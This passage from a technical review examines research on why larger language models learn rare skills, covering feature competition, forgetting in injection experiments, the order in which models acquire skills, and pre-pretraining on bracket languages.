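where L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. With unlimited data the last term vanishes, but A/N^α remains, so a small model has a floor that a large enough model can get below with a finite amount of text. With the exponents of the original Chinchilla fit (0.34 for size and 0.28 for data), the large model needs about ten times as many parameters, provided that its size and data are optimally balanced. Huang and colleagues call this argument phenomenological, because the formula is a fit to observed losses and may fail for unlimited data. It also doesn't identify the skills that the small model would lack.

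### Competition for features

The toy task is a mixture of 32 regression problems. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers. The answer to each problem depends on a few features, which are fixed weighted sums of the inputs, and no two problems share a feature. A network of width N first compresses the input to N numbers. All 32 problems share these numbers, and each has its own output layer that computes the answer from them.

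A feature's strength λ measures how much of the answer it accounts for, and a task's frequency π is its share of the training examples. The utility of a feature is the product

u = π × λ.

Huang and colleagues prove that a network of width N has the lowest loss when it keeps the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task with three features makes up 80% of the data, and a rare task with one feature makes up the other 20%.

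| Feature | Task frequency | Strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Common task, second | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rare task, only | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Common task, third | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

A network of width 2 keeps the common task's first two features and learns nothing about the rare task. Replacing the second of these with the rare task's feature would solve the rare task perfectly but raise the total loss from 0.28 to 0.48. At width 3, the network learns the rare task before it has finished learning the common one. A larger share of rare-task data can replace the extra width. If the rare task made up more than a third of the examples, the network of width 2 would learn it too.

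Unlike a quantum, a task here can be something a network learns only partly, and a simple rare task can come before the finer details of a common one. Trained networks followed the rule closely. When each task had one feature, the k-th most common task should have appeared at width k, and it did, to within the spacing of the widths tested. Narrow networks did not learn the tasks they had missed when they were trained for a million steps instead of 100,000.

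The limit of N features is strict because the toy network is linear. Language models may be able to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A list of utilities, even if someone could write one, therefore wouldn't be enough to predict the width at which a language model acquires a skill. According to The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills*, a team at MIT has based a different explanation of scaling on superposition.

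### Learning and forgetting

The utility rule describes the best network of a given width. Huang and colleagues also claim that, during training, common tasks keep erasing what a small network has learned about rare ones. The common tasks change the shared features only to the extent that the network has not yet learned those tasks. If δ is the common-task signal still to be learned, weighted by frequency, and μ is the highest utility of any common feature, the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most 2√(μδ). A wide network can bring δ close to zero, and the common tasks then hardly disturb the rest of its features. A narrow network always has common features left to learn, so the disturbance continues.

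An example with one neuron shows the forgetting. The neuron points in some direction between the one that solves the common task and the one that solves the rare task, at a small angle θ from the common direction. A training step on the common task multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, so after G such steps

θ_G ≈ (1 − 2η)^G θ₀.

With η = 0.01, the neuron keeps 82% of its progress on the rare task after 10 steps on the common task, but only 13% after 100. With a second neuron, each can specialize in one task, so training on the common task no longer erases progress on the rare one.

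To separate the effect of forgetting from that of rarity, the researchers kept the rare task's overall frequency fixed and varied the gap between its appearances. They withheld the task for G steps, then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. At a frequency of about 6 in 10,000 and 512 examples per batch, a gap of 1,280 steps puts nearly 400 rare examples in one batch. Narrow networks improved on the rare task after each of these batches but lost the improvement before the next one, while wide networks kept enough of it to improve further. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but narrow ones much more.

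Forgetting may not explain all of the gap's effect on final performance. The optimizer, a version of Adam, rescales its updates, and the researchers also capped the gradient's size, so four hundred examples in one batch move the weights much less than the same examples spread over many batches. The decline between sightings is better evidence of forgetting, because it shows the network losing what it had learned.

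### Two artificial tasks in real pretraining text

Testing this in a language model requires knowing how often a skill occurs in the training text, which is hard to measure because the same skill can appear in many forms. An injection experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the frequency.

Huang and colleagues drew 100 arbitrary tokens from the model's vocabulary and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that indicates whether the first has the smaller value. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means yes. In the modular addition task, the third token's value is the sum of the first two tokens' values, modulo 100. Each task has 10,000 possible instances, half for training and half for testing. To inject an instance, they replaced the first four tokens of a training sequence with the instance's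 three tokens and an end-of-document token.

The models use the OLMo architecture and come in five sizes, labelled 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B. They trained for about 50,000 steps on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a public pretraining corpus. The researchers give the injected frequencies as 7.8 × 10⁻³ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or about a thousand instances per batch down to one every ten batches. The two upper figures disagree, since one instance per batch corresponds to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ and a thousand to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The counts per batch are the better guide. To check that these frequencies were realistic, the researchers also tracked two skills that occur naturally in the corpus: completing "it has increased from" a given number "to" with a larger number, and ordinary addition below 100.

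Larger models learned both injected tasks at lower frequencies than smaller models. Larger models might simply learn faster, so the researchers compared models at the same general language modelling loss. With roughly 10 to 100 comparison instances per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task once their general loss was the same. At these frequencies, size affected only how quickly the models reached that loss. With one instance per batch, the smaller models followed the larger ones at first and then levelled off, one after another, at different losses. The toy task predicts this pattern, although 50,000 steps cannot show that the plateaus are permanent.

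The gap experiment gave a similar result. When the researchers injected N comparison instances every N batches, with N from 1 to 100, long gaps raised the loss on the task, while short ones made almost no difference. The optimizer may again explain some of the effect.

On modular addition, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies grokked. Huang and colleagues do not specify the delay between fitting the training sums and solving new ones, but their experiment has separate training and test sets, which the OLMoE study lacked, so it is better evidence that something like grokking can occur during language model pretraining, at least for an artificial task. Frequency and repetition vary together in this design. At one instance per batch, each of the 5,000 training sums appears only about ten times, compared with about 10,000 times at a thousand per batch. Small networks in the original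 grokking experiments needed thousands of repetitions, so the models trained at lower frequencies may have failed from too little repetition as well as too little capacity.

### Features and gradients in the OLMo models

A model could do well on the comparison task by memorizing pairs, so the researchers looked for an internal ordering of the 100 tokens. They found one along a single direction in the first layer of a model that had learned the task. When they replaced a token's position along that direction with another token's, the model's answer changed to match the new position in 96% of cases, so the model uses the ordering to answer. Larger models, and models that saw the task more often, developed the ordering sooner.

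For modular addition, the researchers used Fourier analysis on the model's internal representations and counted the frequencies that each explained more than twice an equal share of the variation. Larger models had more of these frequencies, and the count correlated with accuracy on new sums. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not intervene on the frequencies, and Fu and colleagues showed that peaks in a spectrum alone do not establish a usable representation.

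The last test concerned interference. The researchers injected 100 comparison instances every 100 batches and examined the neurons with the largest gradients for the task in the first feedforward layer. They calculated the direction in which the weights should move to improve performance on the task, then measured its cosine similarity with the gradient from a whole batch and with the gradient from ordinary text alone.

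At the injection steps, the similarity for the whole batch was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300M model. In the 20M model, it varied widely even at these steps. The gradient from ordinary text had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and nearly zero (± 0.02) in the 1B model. Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary text interferes with the task in the small model but hardly at all in the large one.

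The swings fit this conclusion better than the averages do. A positive similarity means ordinary text was, on average, pushing the weights in a helpful direction. But the swings may be smaller in the large model simply because random directions are closer to perpendicular when there are more dimensions. Each of these neurons has 192 input weights in the 20M model and 2,048 in the 1B model. If the researchers compared equal numbers of neurons, chance alone would make the swings about three times smaller in the 1B model. The measured swings were four to five times smaller.

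Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the gradient. In the toy task, interference fades because the common tasks' gradients become weak once the network has learned those tasks. The measurements in OLMo show that gradients from ordinary text point in different directions from the injected task's gradient, which avoids interference in another way. A test of the toy mechanism would need to measure how strongly ordinary text changes the task's neurons, and whether this effect weakens as the model learns common skills.

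The larger models also mostly have more attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues suggested for their own toy tasks that each head may be another chance to find the right attention pattern, so some of the advantage of size could come from having more chances. This cannot explain differences between the 300M and 1B models, which both have 16 heads per layer.

### How far the injected tasks resemble natural skills

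The injected tasks occur at the start of a sequence, use three tokens and are unrelated to the surrounding text. A rare natural skill usually shares words, grammar or knowledge with common ones, so training on common skills could strengthen it instead of erasing it. The toy task rules this out by giving every problem its own features, and the injected tasks nearly rule it out too, so they are a favourable case for the theory.

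Huang and colleagues varied complexity only in the toy task, because they found complexity hard to define for language. They tested no model above 4 billion parameters, and they list overtrained models (trained on far more text than is optimal for their size) among the cases they did not check. Their smallest models, however, seem to be overtrained. The model labelled 4M, which has 7 million parameters, was trained on 210 billion tokens, or about 30,000 per parameter, compared with 45 for the largest model.

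A model close to its capacity has little room for anything new. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained two 6-million-parameter models mainly on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. The first model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, while the second could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. This supports the idea that small models run out of space. But Marek and colleagues also found that training on text resembling the original training data reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model did.

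Learning rate also affects forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that even a 14-billion-parameter model forgets catastrophically when fine-tuned at a high learning rate, and that suitable settings largely prevent this. The OLMo experiment used the same learning rate for every size, so some of the larger models' advantage might disappear if each size were trained at its own best learning rate.

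Forgetting of rare material during pretraining is easy to miss. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment that injected single copies of documents into the training of OLMo 2. Checkpoints showed that most of each document's trace disappeared after the model saw it. This loss was not apparent from the final model alone, where early documents were about as detectable as late ones. The late documents were more recent, but they had left a weaker trace to begin with because the learning rate was low when the model saw them.

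### Other injection experiments

An independent study had found sharper thresholds a year earlier. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of fictional people into web text and trained Pythia models of various sizes. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the data or less, and began to improve steadily above 30%. Longer training hardly helped, and at 20% the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. A task that required calculating the slope between two points had similar thresholds, so the effect is not limited to memorized facts.

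Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem, much like the utility rule. A model with limited capacity spends it where each additional unit lowers the loss most, and infrequent biographies lose to web text. Their theory needs no forgetting between sightings. It predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls with model size M as

f ∝ M^−(α+1),

where α is the exponent with which the loss on web text falls with size. The quantization model implies the same relation. Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, and observed 1.152. The theory always gives an exponent above 1, so the informative comparison is between excesses of 0.28 and 0.15, which is less impressive. Still, this is a rare case where someone measured α from the loss curve and used it to predict a separate quantity.

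The same threshold appeared when the researchers discarded some biographies and repeated the rest more often. A model with 410 million parameters had learned almost none of the full set of 1.28 million, but its accuracy rose to 24% when they kept a quarter of the biographies, 37% with half and 40% with 56%. With 62.5% kept, it fell back to nearly zero. They also tested already trained Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models on questions about real facts, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of frequency. Larger models in each family could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, though the effect of size differed between families.

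These thresholds vary by task. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten injection experiments at once in OLMo 2 models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The smallest model could answer some questions about invented facts, but only models with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve injected mathematical word problems, which made up 0.09% of the data. To check whether the experiments affected one another, they briefly trained an existing checkpoint on each kind of injected data, measured its effect on all the others, and found no significant interactions. The ten experiments together changed 1.8% of the training data, and accuracy on untouched benchmark questions was 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for the ordinary model. Researchers could inject tasks of several difficulties into one run, which would help test the role of complexity.

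Changes in training may give small models some of the benefits of size. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained models first on code, mathematics, German or Finnish and then mostly on English. These models ended with a higher English loss than models trained on English throughout. Replacing 30% of the updates with English ones from the start reduced the difference. Harwani and Zheng attribute the difference to early data taking up capacity, but the models that began with other data had also seen less English, and the replacement gave them more. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of data order from the effect of the amount of English.

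### Comparing countries in ordinary text

The closest natural counterpart comes from *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The first experiments used models with 163 million parameters, trained on web text with added examples of the task. Models never learned to compare areas when they had no added examples, or when the examples made up only 0.01% of the data. At 0.1%, the skill began to appear after about 2,500 steps, and at 1%, within the first 1,000.

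Size made a similar difference in the OLMo 2 models, which trained on natural text without injected examples. The 32-billion-parameter model began to compare areas correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never did, and ended up choosing a country by its position in the question.

This shows that the size threshold occurs for a recognizable skill in ordinary pretraining, but the cause is less certain than in the injection experiments. Comparing areas also requires knowing the areas of many countries, and a small model might lack that knowledge even if questions comparing them were common. Chan and colleagues could not vary the training text of the OLMo 2 models. Continuing to train the 7-billion-parameter model with added comparison examples would show whether more frequent examples can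 make up for its size.

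## The order in which skills are learned

Language models learned to compare the areas of countries sooner when examples of the comparison made up more of their training text. This fits the first of three claims that researchers make about the order in which networks acquire skills: that they learn frequent skills before rare ones, simple skills before complex ones, and components before the skills built from them. These claims are easy to confuse because they often predict the same order. For example, a model may learn to turn "run" into "running" before it learns to turn "run" into "RUNNING". Any of the three claims could explain this, because "running" is more common in text and simpler to produce, and producing it is one of the two steps toward "RUNNING".

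Changing how often each form appears in the data can test whether a model learns skills in order of frequency or learns component skills first. If frequency determines the order, the model should learn "RUNNING" first when capitalized examples greatly outnumber plain ones. If producing the capitalized form depends on the plain form, the model should still learn the plain form first.

### Common words and short contexts

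Multitask parity isolates the effect of frequency because its subtasks are equally complex and none is part of another. In language models, the best evidence about frequency also comes from interventions like the one with countries, where the researchers chose how many examples to add.

Most of the evidence about simplicity comes from watching models learn ordinary text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared language models with n-gram models, which predict a word from the n − 1 words before it by counting sequences in a corpus. Across more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the language models' predictions first came to resemble those of a 1-gram model, which uses only the frequency of each word, then those of a 2-gram model, and so on up to a 5-gram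 model.

Chang and colleagues had already seen this progression in one kind of transformer. Michaelov and colleagues also found it in Mamba and RWKV, two architectures that do not use standard attention. When they trained all three kinds of model on the same text in the same order, any two models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onward. The order therefore seems to depend more on the text than on the architecture.

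However, this progression does not show whether models learn short sequences before long ones because they are simpler or because they are more frequent. Any particular five-word sequence is much rarer than the words in it, so a model that learned the most frequent patterns first would show the same progression. Toy tasks can separate these explanations by varying complexity while holding frequency constant.

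### Parities built from other parities

In multitask parity, no subtask is built from others, and the quantization model also assumes that quanta are independent. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) adds dependence in a task called compositional multitask sparse parity. No two subtasks share a position, but several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the positions in the selected subtasks. Examples with one control bit on are atomic, and those with several on are composite.

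Suppose subtask 1 uses positions 1, 4 and 6, subtask 2 uses positions 2, 3 and 9, and the task bits are 101101001. For subtask 1 the relevant bits are 1, 1 and 1, so the answer is 1. For subtask 2 they are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0. With both control bits on, five of the six relevant bits are ones, so the answer is 1. Because the positions don't overlap, the composite answer is always the sum of the atomic answers modulo 2:

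y₁₂ = (y₁ + y₂) mod 2.

A network that can already solve both subtasks only has to combine two bits.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on four atomic subtasks, each with four hidden positions among 64 task bits, and on the composite of all four. All five tasks were equally common in the data, so differences in frequency could not determine the order. The networks learned the atomic subtasks first. Of 40 networks with two hidden layers, 27 also learned the composite within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When the data contained only the composite, none of 40 networks learned it within that limit, even though they saw five times as many examples of it.

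The size of the search helps explain this. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen. A network trained without the atomic subtasks has to find all sixteen positions before any of them helps it predict the answer.

Comparing results with and without the atomic subtasks is more informative than the order of learning, because a network that simply learned easier tasks first would also have learned the subtasks before the composite. Replacing the subtasks with parities of four other positions would be better still, since these would be just as simple but not part of the composite.

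Comparing networks of different depths is another way to check whether they reuse the components. A network with two hidden layers can compute the atomic answers in the first and combine them in the second. These networks learned the composite much faster than networks with one hidden layer, and somewhat more reliably (27 of 40 succeeded, compared with 19). But the networks with one hidden layer also learned faster with the atomic subtasks than without them, even though they have no later layer in which to combine the answers, so some of the benefit must have another source. The atomic subtasks may help simply by drawing the network's weights toward the sixteen positions that matter.

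Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks have effects this strong. The nearest counterpart in a language model is BERT's sudden acquisition of syntax. Suppressing an attention structure in BERT delayed the grammatical ability that seems to depend on it.

### Artificial grammars

Synthetic grammars involve skills that differ in generality, and an experimenter can measure each one throughout training. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on an artificial language with sentences like "tall man slowly walked to small library". The language has a grammar and rules about which words fit together, so "telephone" cannot be the subject of "walked". In most of the training examples, the model wrote sentences freely. In a tenth it had to unscramble a sentence, and in another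 tenth it had to write one containing given words.

The model Lubana and colleagues studied produced grammatical sentences after about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps it suddenly began to combine subjects, verbs and objects correctly, and its unscrambling improved soon afterward. It began to generalize about which descriptions fit which nouns only after about 10,000 steps. They conclude that a model first acquires general structures and then improves quickly on the narrower tasks that need them.

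They explain the last transition with percolation theory, the study of how separate clusters in a network join up. Imagine a graph with nouns on one side and properties on the other, where a line connects each pair that the model has seen together. If the text describes a man walking, a stoic man and a lawyer walking, then a path leads from "lawyer" to "stoic", and the model could infer that lawyers can be stoic without having read it. With few lines, the graph consists of small clusters and most such inferences are impossible. A large connected cluster appears when the number of lines reaches about

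√(E × K),

where E is the number of nouns and K the number of properties. For 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, the size of one class in this language, the threshold is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

The theory predicts that four times as many properties should delay the transition by a factor of two. Lubana and colleagues found this scaling for matching nouns with descriptions. But the point at which the model could unscramble sentences that require such matching moved in proportion to K^1.5, where K is the number of properties. That is a factor of eight for four times as many properties, and they have no explanation for it. The theory therefore predicts how the delay scales for learning the general structure, but not for learning a skill that depends on it. The observed order may also have a simpler explanation, since every sentence gives practice in grammar, while any particular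 pair of words is rare.

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) divided other grammars into subgrammars, each of which generates one kind of phrase. They proved that a model's excess loss (the amount above the lowest attainable loss) is the sum of its excess losses on the subgrammars. When they trained small transformers, the loss fell on all the subgrammars in parallel instead of on the simple ones first. In the two grammars they use to illustrate this, the main subgrammars occur about equally often, so differences in frequency were unlikely to produce an order.

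Schulz and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Cagnetta and Wyart, whose networks learned in stages and used context from further back at each stage. Those networks predicted only the last symbol of each string, and their grammars had no recursion. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) describes the mechanism behind such stages. The network groups strings that have similar correlations with what it must predict, then groups those groups, reconstructing the tree level by level. So whether a network learns in stages seems to depend on the grammar and on what the network has to predict.

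A third line of work trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both a correct rule and a superficial one. Zhao and colleagues later adopted this task. With "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves "does" to the front, while the superficial rule moves "doesn't" because it comes first. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) introduced the term "structural grokking" for models that adopt the correct rule long after their accuracy on ordinary test sentences has levelled off. This appears to be a clear case of models learning a simple rule before a complex one.

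Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, showed that the result depends on the training data. They trained models on different mixtures of the ambiguous question examples and statements that the models only had to copy, with 50 runs per mixture. No run learned the correct rule when none of the statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" above, but most runs learned it when all of them did. With both kinds in the mixture, many runs fluctuated between the rules, although their accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues argue that the late switch to the correct rule occurs only when parts of the data favour different rules. Otherwise the model learns one rule directly, so the superficial rule is not a necessary first step.

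### A shared order in ten language models

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test in language models, using 91 short tasks. Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a string or forming a plural, and 38 are composites that chain simple operations. One composite requires translating "hola" into English and reversing the result to give "olleh". The models come from four families (Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360) and have 410 million to 13 billion parameters. In general, they learned to copy first, then to change letter case, then to form plurals and participles, then to translate. They learned many composites and reasoning tasks last or not at all. *Logic Before Language* (2026) has since reused the task suite to compare the learning order in models trained first on formal languages.

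The rank correlations average 0.81 across 45 pairs of models and range from 0.64 to 0.93. The study's text lists nine models, which would make only 36 pairs, but its table of correlations includes a tenth, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

With nine models, Liu and colleagues also compared four definitions of when a task emerges.

| Definition of emergence | Mean rank correlation | Lowest pair |
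|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the model's best accuracy on the task | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's best accuracy on the task | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Learning orders may agree less under relative thresholds because weak models have low best scores, but the treatment of unlearned tasks could also contribute. Under a fixed threshold, all the tasks that a model never learns tie for last place. Suppose two models fail to learn the same 50 tasks out of 100 and learn the other 50 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would still average about 0.86. If they failed to learn the same 25 tasks instead, it would average about 0.57. A relative threshold removes most of these ties, because a model reaches half of its own best score on almost any task where it scores above zero.

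Such ties show that models agree on which tasks are too hard, but not that they learn the other tasks in the same order. Recomputing the correlations from only the tasks that both models learned would show how much of the 0.81 reflects agreement about order.

The spacing of the checkpoints also limits what the study can show. Liu and colleagues used about twenty checkpoints per model, so in the longer runs the checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Skills that a model learns in that period would all appear to emerge at the first checkpoint.

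### Late because of multiplication

Liu and colleagues tested whether models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that combine them. In 54 of 76 cases (71%), the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one component, and in three before both. Those three all involve finding a first letter. A shortcut may explain some of the exceptions. One composite asks for the first letter of the Spanish translation of an English word. For "hello" the answer is h, from "hola", so a model could get this right by copying the first letter of the English word.

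The 54 cases are weaker evidence than they seem. A composite counts as agreeing with the hypothesis if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its components, and such ties are likely when checkpoints are coarse. A composite also counts if the model never learns it, and most of the composites that involve reversing a word stayed near zero throughout training.

Scoring creates a further difficulty. Liu and colleagues scored by exact match, so a composite, like a five-digit sum, has more ways to fail than any of its parts. Suppose a model forms participles correctly 80% of the time and capitalizes correctly 80% of the time, and errors in the two steps are independent. It then produces "RUNNING" correctly with probability

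0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

Suppose a skill counts as learned at 80% accuracy, and a composite task requires two steps whose errors are independent. When a model reaches 80% on each step, it gets the composite right only 64% of the time. To reach 80% on the composite, it needs about 89.4% accuracy on each step, since 0.894² ≈ 0.8. If accuracy on each step rises by one percentage point per five billion tokens, the composite will reach 80% about 47 billion tokens after its components, even if the model could chain the two steps perfectly from the start. With three steps at 80% each, accuracy on the composite would be 51%.

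Similarly, in the artificial grammars, a model can't reach its lowest loss on whole sentences before it does so on every part, because its excess loss on whole sentences is the sum of its excess losses on the parts. The model therefore finishes learning whole sentences last, even when it learns all the parts in parallel.

A better test would compare the composite's accuracy with the product of its components' accuracies at each checkpoint. If the composite scores about 64% when both components score 80%, the model probably has nothing more to learn to combine them. If it scores 20%, combining them is probably a separate skill that the model hasn't learned yet. A score well above 64% would suggest that the model is using a shortcut, or that errors on the two components tend to occur on the same words. Liu and colleagues have already measured all the accuracies this comparison requires.

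They also predicted composite tasks' learning curves from those of related tasks. Across 26 composites, the mean R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. This R² is a squared correlation, so it measures how well the shape of the predicted curve matches the real one, but not whether the predicted accuracies are correct. If the real accuracies are 0%, 40% and 80% and the predicted ones are 0%, 20% and 40%, the R² is 1. Curves that rise steadily also tend to correlate with one another, so the average curve of the other tasks would be a useful baseline.

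The average error also measures height. It was between 7 and 20 percentage points when all other tasks were available for the prediction. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks, it grew by 13.5 points on average, while R² changed much less and rose in two models. They take this as a sign that composites share something their components lack. But the scoring rule could explain part of the larger error, because multiplication alone would make composites score lower than their components, by 16 points in the example above.

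### Tasks that help without being components

Liu and colleagues defined a component by how they had built the task, whereas Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it!*, defined a prerequisite by its effect on learning. Under their definition, skill A is a prerequisite of skill B if a model trained on an equal mixture of A and B needs no more data to learn B than a model trained on B alone. The two definitions can conflict. In three-digit addition, the ones digit of the answer doesn't depend on the tens digits, yet a model learned to predict the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when half of its training examples were for predicting the tens digit. The tens digit is therefore a prerequisite for the ones digit by the *Skill-it!* definition, even though in the calculation the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones digits.

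Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in natural language. For the same amount of training, a model's loss on writing questions in Spanish was 4% lower when only a quarter of its examples were of that task than when all of them were. The other examples were of writing questions in English and answering questions in both languages.

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) investigates why one task helps another by training small transformers on operations such as finding a maximum, finding a median and modular addition. A model trained on all three together learned the maximum first, then the median, then addition. It also learned addition in half as many steps as a model trained on addition alone. Models that had first learned the maximum and the median could learn addition with about a seventh as many parameters. Neither operation is a step in addition,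 so learning the components of addition first cannot explain the benefit.

The researchers suspected that the easier tasks teach a model how numbers are ordered, which it cannot tell from the arbitrary symbols that represent them. To test this, they replaced the addition table with one that gave each pair of numbers a fixed but arbitrary answer. Training on the maximum and the median now made the table harder to learn, doubling the number of parameters the model needed. In another test by Both and colleagues, addition did not become easier alongside a task that alternates addition and subtraction, though the two tasks need almost the same calculation. In the mixture with the maximum and the median, the model's embeddings showed an ordering of the numbers before its accuracy on addition rose, as one would expect if the ordering helps.

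Meng and colleagues show that a larger mixture can also make a model learn skills less well. Their model found predecessors with 72% accuracy after pretraining on eight integer tasks, but with only 21% accuracy after pretraining on sixteen. Accuracy on addition, which was in both mixtures, fell from 86% to 35%. The number of training steps was the same, so each task in the larger mixture received about half as many examples. Doubling the training raised accuracy on predecessors only to 36%, so having fewer examples per task does not seem to explain the whole loss. Competition for the model's limited capacity might explain the rest.

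The same models were poor at combining what they had learned. Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking a remainder, and both operations were among the pretraining tasks. After twenty examples of modular addition, the model pretrained on eight tasks was right only 8% of the time. Twenty examples is very few, and the model may have been weak at remainders. But if it was good at both operations, its low score would mean that combining them is a separate skill, and comparing that score with the product of its accuracies on the two operations would show this.

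## Toy tasks as training data and as tests of architectures

Practice on one toy task can make another easier to learn. For example, small transformers needed less training to learn modular addition when they also learned maxima and medians. Researchers have tried the same thing with natural language by training a model on artificial data first and ordinary text afterward, which they call pre-pretraining. Others use toy tasks to choose between network designs before a large training run. Both practices have had some success on real text. However, a toy task could be useful for either purpose even if language models don't learn the way toy networks do, so these successes don't show that they do.

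### Brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues trained transformers on formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) before training them on English. They proposed that a formal language helps only if it is hierarchical, as English is when one clause sits inside another, and robustly learnable, meaning that a transformer trained on short strings can handle longer ones. They made learnability precise with C-RASP, a restricted programming language. If a C-RASP program can define a formal language, some transformer can recognize the language, and earlier work suggests that transformers trained on it will generalize to longer strings.

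| Language | Example | Hierarchical | Definable in C-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck: one type of bracket | ((())) | Yes | Yes |
| k-Dyck: several types, properly nested | ([{}]) | Yes | No |
| k-Shuffle Dyck: several types that may cross | ([{])} | Yes | Yes |
| Copying: a string followed by itself | 123123 | No | No |

Most experiments used the 160-million-parameter Pythia architecture, trained from scratch on about 665 million tokens of English web text. With 64 types of bracket, k-Shuffle Dyck led to the lowest loss on English, followed by k-Dyck. Both did better than the same amount of extra English, although the extra English had its own warm-up period and so was not quite the same as longer training. Random strings raised the loss, and copying did not help at any duration. k-Shuffle Dyck worked best with 30 million tokens, and its benefit shrank beyond that.

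Hu and colleagues then trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.63 billion tokens. When they trained the model on brackets first, it reached the same final loss after 1.10 billion tokens, 33% fewer. Both runs were very short for a model of that size, and Hu and colleagues say the benefit at larger scales is unknown.

The results support the hierarchy condition better than the learnability condition. On grammar and overall loss, k-Shuffle Dyck was not significantly better than k-Dyck, which C-RASP cannot define. 1-Dyck meets both conditions but lowered the loss less than k-Dyck did, perhaps because it has only two symbols and k-Dyck has 128. Copying meets neither condition, so its poor results can't show which one matters.

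Brackets might also help because of simple statistics, such as which symbols tend to follow each other. To test this, Hu and colleagues generated strings with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples as k-Shuffle Dyck, but without its rule that every bracket must close. These strings helped less than k-Shuffle Dyck itself. Strings that matched its triples helped more than those that matched only pairs, and strings that matched only single symbols helped least, so local statistics may account for some of the benefit.

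They also tested whether the model keeps using attention heads it developed for brackets. After pre-pretraining, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They trained the whole model on English, then kept only those heads and replaced each of the other heads' outputs with its average. The loss on English was 4.23, compared with 4.76 when they kept a random half and 5.90 when they kept the half that mattered least for brackets. Accuracy on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences was 69%, 65% and 58%, respectively.

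The heads that process brackets therefore remain important for English, but they may do a different job there. Training on English may build on whatever heads are already well developed. Repeating the test with the copying language would help, because copying did not lower the loss. If the heads developed for copying also remained important, the reuse of heads could not explain why brackets help. The bracket heads were also not enough for every test that looks hierarchical. When the model had only those heads, its accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell by 12 percentage points. Hu and colleagues suggest that such tests depend more on the forms of words than on matching distant words.

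### Recall from 10% to 98%

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of artificial data, including sorting lists, removing duplicates and simulating a cellular automaton. Its most striking result was on a recall test, in which the model reads 30 pairs of keys and values, then one of the keys, and has to supply its value. Pre-pretraining on balanced brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98%, averaged over ten seeds.

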